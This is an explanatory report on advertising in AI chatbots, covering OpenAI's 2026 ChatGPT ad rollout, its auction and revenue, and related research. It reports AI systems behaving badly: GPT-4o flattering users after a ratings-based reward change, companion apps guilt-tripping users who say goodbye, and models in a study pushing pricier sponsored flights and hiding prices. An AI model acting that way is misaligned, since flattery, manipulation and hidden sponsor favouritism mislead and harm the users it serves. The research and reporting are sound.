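Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, two researchers at Cambridge, think the attention merchant's successor will sell people's intentions. Their paper, *Beware the Intention Economy*, appeared in the Harvard Data Science Review on 30 December 2024. Naughton (2026), in *Big tech profited from our attention*, explains that the attention economy sells access to people through advertising, whereas the intention economy would trade in signals that forecast what people will do, from buying cinema tickets to voting, and would shape their intentions before they act. Because people confide in chatbots, their conversations would supply far better signals than searches or "likes". Chaudhary told SciTechDaily that companies could "sell our desires before we have even fully comprehended what they are".

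Part of this is older than chatbots. Google already sold access to people who had stated an intention by typing "life insurance". The new part would be a market in intentions that people haven't yet stated, perhaps with a chatbot nudging them along. The evidence for such a market is thin. Chaudhary and Penn cite a 2023 post in which OpenAI asked for "data that expresses human intention", but by Olson's account the company wanted it to train its models. They also cite an Apple tool that helps Siri predict what someone may do next. Both examples show that companies are interested in intentions, but neither involves selling them.

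Shuwei Fang takes the idea further in the Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects*. Advertisers now bid on words people have already searched for, and Fang imagines them bidding to influence what people will ask next. She believes the century-long rule of the attention merchants is ending, so she uses Wu's phrase to describe a break with the history he describes. She concedes that the full version of this might be decades away or never come.

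### Flattery without advertisements

Olson wrote that the subscription model behind chatbots was at least "healthy for our wellbeing". Yet only weeks earlier ChatGPT, which carried no advertisements, had shown the best-known case of sycophancy so far. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. On 2 May it said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trials with users looked good.

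The cause resembled the one in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, and no advertiser was involved. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that people who tried the flattering version had been more likely to come back each day. It also reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told staff in October to aim for 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, are another test. Chai shows pop-up ads, and its users spent an average of 72 minutes a day on it in September 2024, according to Olson. But Replika, which mainly sells a subscription that can turn the chatbot into a romantic partner, has also tried to get users attached. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies were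 attempts to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty. Replika was among the apps that did this. One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

So advertising isn't necessary for a company to want engagement or for a model to flatter. But OpenAI in 2025 is an imperfect example of this, because it may already have had an interest in ads. According to Greenwell, an internal forecast that surfaced in April 2025 projected $25 billion from "free user monetization" by 2029. A company that expects to sell its audience later has reason to build it now, as Facebook did. With ads, a company may also earn money from each extra conversation with a nonpaying user, which would otherwise only be a cost.

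### The quarrel over the first ChatGPT ads

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described advertising as a "last resort", according to LexisNexis' *ChatGPT's ads pivot ends AI's age of innocence*. At Harvard in 2024 he said that he hated ads and found their combination with AI "uniquely unsettling". By March 2025 he was wondering aloud whether there was a tasteful way to do them, and that October he said he loved the ads on Instagram. Turley had suggested in a 2025 interview that ChatGPT might not be "an ads-y product", because its appeal was that no other party came between the user and the best answer. OpenAI announced the ads on 16 January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on 9 February, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic. It promised to keep them separate from the answers. The company needed the money to meet its computing costs, for which Greenwell cites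 a reported figure of $1.4 trillion.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI as a researcher, resigned as the tests began and explained why in the New York Times. She expected the first ads to follow the company's rules but worried that later versions might not, once the revenue had given OpenAI a strong reason to override them. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself. She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies and then let both promises lapse. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses and relationships, believing it had nothing to sell them. Hitzig suggested other ways to fund free access, such as subsidizing it from what businesses pay. Her forecast is close to Wu's account of Google, in which the early ads were good and the problems came with growth.

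Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, turned the issue into a sales campaign. It published a pledge to keep Claude free of ads and said it would explain itself if it ever had to revisit the decision. It also made four satirical commercials, two of them for the Super Bowl, in which an assistant interrupts its advice to sell something. Fortune (2026) lists their headlines as "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation". According to *Anthropic Just Dropped a Super Bowl Attack Ad on OpenAI* (Harvey, 2026), a 30-second slot reportedly cost $8 million. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so the pledge cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI. A marketing scholar at the Wisconsin School of Business judged the campaign effective positioning for a challenger brand.

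Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reports that Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest" and said Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people. According to the report, he also wrote that OpenAI would never run ads like those in the commercials because its users would reject them, and that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people in the whole United States used Claude. He had a point about the format, since OpenAI had announced labelled ads outside the answer. His point about access is also serious, and Wu concedes that free content reaches more people, though Claude has a limited free version too. But Hitzig had asked whether OpenAI would keep its rules once it depended on ad revenue, and Altman's argument about who can afford a chatbot is not relevant to that question.

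### The case for relevant ads

Kim (2026), in *Of course they're putting ads in AI*, makes a broader version of the access argument, crediting advertising with paying for universal access to the internet. Kim works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

Eric Seufert, a digital advertising analyst, offers a fuller economic defence in Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising*, a podcast whose sponsors sell advertising measurement. Before ChatGPT carried any ads, he was arguing that OpenAI would turn to them. He reasons that a subscription earns only what a user will pay for the product, while an ad auction earns what other companies will pay to reach that user at a given moment. Only about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users subscribed in 2025, according to a Financial Times figure he quotes in *Affiliate links, personalized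 ads, and chatbot revenue optimization*, so a company that refuses ads earns nothing from the rest.

Seufert calls advertising "demand routing" and denies that it creates demand. He means that a good ad leads someone who already wants a thing to the product that suits them best. A chatbot can do this better than a search engine because it can ask questions first. A person who asks how to get around Disney World without a car may turn out to need a hotel near the monorail.

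He agrees that people would stop trusting an assistant whose answers advertisers could alter. He would therefore keep two systems separate. One writes the answer, while the other reads the conversation, rules out sensitive subjects, and then chooses a labelled ad or shows none. A company could still place ads badly or show too many, but he regards those as design mistakes that a careful company can avoid.

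This addresses the fear that an advertiser will buy a place in the answer, but does less to address the fear that the company will train the chatbot to keep people talking. Seufert himself calls chatbots "engagement sinks". A search engine succeeds by sending people away with one click, while a chatbot keeps them, and each further question is another chance to show an ad. This gives the company a reason to prefer answers that invite another question, even if no advertiser influences them.

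Separation may also be harder than it sounds when the chatbot recommends products for a commission. *If we use AI to make decisions for us* describes a small trial in which the writer turned several bicycle makers' product pages into tidy text files, gave Claude access to them and the open web, and asked for recommendations. Claude was not told to favour the bicycles in the files, but it recommended them more often, probably because the files were easier to use. The trial was informal, but it suggests that a company could skew recommendations by supplying better information about the products that earn it a commission.

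Perplexity, an AI search company, tried advertising before OpenAI did. From 2024 it displayed sponsored follow-up questions. Someone who asked about job hunting might see one about how to use the recruitment site Indeed. In April 2025 its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, was still talking about building a browser that would track people's hotels and restaurants for "hyper-personalised" ads. By February 2026 the company had dropped advertising. *The Price Of Answers* quotes its explanation to the Financial Times that a user has to believe "this is the best possible answer" to keep using the product and pay for it. Perplexity sells subscriptions, so it had a financial reason as well as a principled one to drop ads. Its retreat suggests that distrust can cost a company more than ads bring in, at least when it depends on paying users.

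## Ads in ChatGPT since February 2026: how they work and what tests show

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, around the time Perplexity gave them up. The first ads were small labelled cards below the answer, shown only to some adults in the United States. Since then OpenAI has changed how it sells ads, where it sells them and what they look like. It says it has never let them affect an answer.

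### How an ad reaches a user

OpenAI limited its ad test to logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that by May, advertisers in the US could also reach people who had not logged in. OpenAI does not show ads on its more expensive plans, or to account holders who say they are under 18 or whom its software predicts to be under 18.

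Free users can turn off ads by accepting fewer messages a day, but Go users have to move to a more expensive plan to avoid them. A Go subscriber is much like Wu's taxi passenger, who sees ads after paying for the ride. Unlike the passenger, though, US subscribers could know what they were buying, because OpenAI announced Go's US launch and its plan for ads on the same day.

When someone asks ChatGPT for dinner party recipes, the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts on similar subjects close together. It uses both to find ads that might fit. A language model trained for the purpose also reads the chat and picks candidate ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes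 the model as following what the user wants over several turns. If the user has left personalization on, the system can also use their past chats, stored memories and the ads they have clicked or hidden.

Advertisers write a "context hint" of up to 280 characters describing the conversations they want to advertise in, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). The hint guides the matching but doesn't guarantee a match, and advertisers can't reserve a keyword as they can on a search engine.

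An auction then decides among the candidates. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls it "relevance-weighted" and "second-price" without giving a formula. In the usual version of such an auction,

*score = bid × relevance*

and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. With invented numbers, a meal-kit company bids $3 a click and has a relevance of 0.9, which gives a score of 2.7. An airline bids $5, but its relevance is only 0.4, so it scores 2.0. The meal-kit company wins and pays about $2.22. The airline would have needed to bid more than $6.75. Weighting by relevance keeps a rich advertiser from buying its way into every conversation, though OpenAI calculates the relevance and can change how much it counts.

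Users can dismiss an ad, ask why they are seeing it, delete their ad data and turn off personalization. Turning off personalization doesn't stop ads, because OpenAI can select them using only the current conversation. OpenAI gives advertisers totals for views, clicks, spending and conversions (purchases, sign-ups and other actions they want), but not chats or personal details.

Advertisers send OpenAI more information than they receive from it. An advertiser can put a "pixel", a piece of tracking code, on its website that sends OpenAI data on what people do after they click an ad. OpenAI can therefore learn a good deal about what its users buy while keeping its promise about conversations.

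### The five principles and who can check them

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles on 16 January, before the first ad ran:

- Mission alignment: advertising supports the company's mission and makes AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI always labels them and keeps them separate.
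- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalization and clear their ad data, and there will always be a way to avoid ads.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

Anyone with a free account can check the labels and settings, and advertisers know what is in the reports they receive. The pledge about time spent is much harder to check, because an outsider would have to see what OpenAI's engineers aim for when they train and test a model. The pledge is also narrow, since it doesn't cover daily visits or messages per visit. Three months before the pledge, the head of ChatGPT was reportedly asking staff for 5 percent more daily users.

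Answer independence is partly checkable. OpenAI says one system writes the answer and another picks the ad, much as Eric Seufert had recommended. One practical reason to keep them separate is that a fault in the ad system then doesn't delay the reply. The separation should also stop an advertiser's bid from changing an answer while ChatGPT writes it, but it doesn't address Daniel Barcay's worry that commercial results could shape the model's training. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users can't audit for subtle changes of this kind without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process.

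Outsiders could still put the same questions to ChatGPT from free and ad-free accounts and count how often advertisers' products come up. This would quickly reveal crude favouritism, but slight favouritism would take many more answers to detect. If ChatGPT normally named a brand in 20 percent of its answers and sponsorship raised that to 22 percent, a tester would need roughly 6,500 answers from each kind of account to have a good chance of noticing. The comparison would fail if both kinds of account used the same model, altered to favour advertisers.

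In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of ad dismissal, but it gave no figures and did not explain how it measured trust. People may rarely dismiss the ads because they find them useful or because they have stopped noticing them.

### What advertisers have gained

In Wu's history, a company that starts to depend on advertising keeps accommodating advertisers. ChatGPT's first ten months with ads mostly fit that account. At launch, advertisers paid per thousand views. On 5 May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced cost-per-click sales and a trial version of Ads Manager, a website where US businesses could buy ads without an agency. It also described tools for tracking purchases and said better measurement was among advertisers' top requests.

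At that point, an ad was still a small logo with text. OpenAI's advertising executives were saying that ads must not harm the user's experience and that advertisers' returns came second, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S*.

By August advertisers could ask OpenAI to look for people likely to buy, and target ads by location or at "custom audiences", which usually means lists of people the advertiser already knows. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) described these tools and announced ads in 31 more countries. That month Digiday also reported a new carousel that shows several products side by side, drawn from retailers' listings. Until then each ad had featured one product from one advertiser.

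By the end of August, most ChatGPT ad campaigns were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Time spent matters less to revenue when ads sell by the click, so OpenAI now has less reason than in February to make ChatGPT hard to leave, and more reason to turn conversations towards shopping.

ChatGPT ads spread quickly beyond the United States, reaching Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the spring and Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, counted 63 listed countries by 24 September, and OpenAI put the number at 89 in October.

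Days before OpenAI announced its first revenue milestone, some agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that the ads did not perform, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). John Battelle had predicted that poor performance would push OpenAI into altering the chatbot itself, but so far the company has visibly altered only the advertising.

OpenAI's most ambitious ad format is the Sponsored Agent, announced on 16 September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Users who click an ad can start a conversation with a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser and ask about a product's specifications or uses. OpenAI is testing the format with some US advertisers. It labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat, according to a Korean report by 최 (2026), *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*.

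That technically complies with answer independence. But a Sponsored Agent lets the advertiser respond to a person's particular doubts, which is the ability that worried Schneier and Sanders. The user at least has to click first and knows who is paying.

On 5 October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced larger picture ads that would appear while ChatGPT generates an image, starting with a US test later that month. OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them separate from the generated image, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Of all the changes, this one looks most like the spread of advertising into new territory that Wu describes, because the ads fill a moment when the user is waiting and has little else to look at.

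In November, OpenAI signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software places ads across many websites, to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. The deals suggest that OpenAI had more space than it could sell. OpenAI's own system still controls the ads. If a shortage of suitable ads has kept the ad load down, users may see many more ads as advertisers arrive, without any change in policy.

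Advertisers have gained better targeting, richer formats and more places to appear, but as of December OpenAI still keeps ads out of ChatGPT's answers, as it described in January. It has announced no sponsored recommendations.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. Microsoft shows them in its Copilot assistant. Both companies can fill these slots with ads from campaigns that advertisers already run with them, according to *LLM Ads Explained*, whereas OpenAI had to build a sales operation from scratch.

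In December 2025, Meta, by contrast, began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, so a chat can be worth money to an advertiser even if no ad appears in it. Hale (2026) reported in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* that Amazon, already one of the largest sellers of advertising, agreed in September to let its advertisers place ads in ChatGPT.

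### How much money the ads bring in

OpenAI announced on 31 August that ads had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion. In early December its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at an industry event that the figure had been $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), nobody yet knows whether that pace will outlast the shopping season.

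ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so $3 billion a year in ad revenue is $2.50 per user. At the pace before the holidays, it was about $1.67. A Go subscription brings in $96 a year, 38 times the $2.50, and Go subscribers also see ads. The average understates what OpenAI earns from each person who sees ads, because the 1.2 billion include people on ad-free plans, people under 18 and people in countries without ads. If only half of the users saw ads, the figure would be $5.

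The number of clicks needed is also modest. OpenAI suggests advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. If all the revenue came from clicks at $4 each, $3 billion would require 750 million clicks a year, fewer than one per weekly user. The real number could be higher, since winning bidders often pay less than their maximum, or lower, since OpenAI also sells ads by the view.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. Fortune reported in December that the company's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Ads are 6 percent of that at the holiday pace and 4 percent at the earlier pace, so OpenAI can afford to turn down an advertiser who wants a place in the answer.

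OpenAI aimed for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). It will probably miss the first target by a wide margin. Even if ads had earned at an annual rate of $1 billion from the first day to the end of August, $2 billion from then until the holidays and $3 billion for the rest of the year, the total for 2026 would be only about $1.3 billion.

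Meeting the 2030 target would require 33 times the Cyber Monday pace. The target equals $83 for each of today's users, nearly the price of a Go subscription. A target this large could put OpenAI under the same pressure for growth that Wu blames for Google's turn.

### Tests of the ads and of the models

The published tests of ChatGPT's ads mostly concern whether they sell. OpenAI has publicized results from the measurement companies it works with. One reported that WeightWatchers paid 15.3 percent less for each customer it gained through ChatGPT ads than through its paid search ads. That figure attributes to the ads every sale that followed them, including sales that would have happened anyway. Another company tested whether the ads produced additional sales and found a statistically significant increase for Dose, a wellness brand. OpenAI chose to publicize these successes, and neither result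 shows whether the buyers were well served.

Researchers have had to simulate advertising inside chatbot answers to study its effects. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Addison Wu and colleagues tested 23 models in situations where the user's interest conflicted with a sponsor's. The paper has no connection with Tim Wu's book. In one situation, the model helped a user choose a flight, with instructions that favoured a sponsored airline whose ticket cost almost twice as much as an equally good one. Most of the models put the company's interest first in many of the situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive flight 83 percent of the time. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, brought up the sponsored option in 94 percent of cases in which the user was already trying to buy something else. Some models also hid prices when comparing them would hurt the sponsor.

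A model in this experiment followed the instructions of the company running it, so the results show what a chatbot would do if its maker told it to favour sponsors. OpenAI says it gives ChatGPT no such instruction, and the results are not evidence that advertisers can pay to change ChatGPT's answers. They do suggest that the model would mostly comply if OpenAI did give that instruction, so users depend on the company's policy and on whoever can hold the company to it.

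Users would be unlikely to notice if ChatGPT began hiding ads in its answers. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalized product mentions into its answers. They divided 179 people among versions with no ads, labelled ads and unlabelled ads. Participants had trouble spotting the advertising, and they rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. When they learned about the ads, they called them manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less. If ChatGPT's users reacted the same way, satisfaction scores would fall only when somebody exposed the hidden advertising, not when it began.
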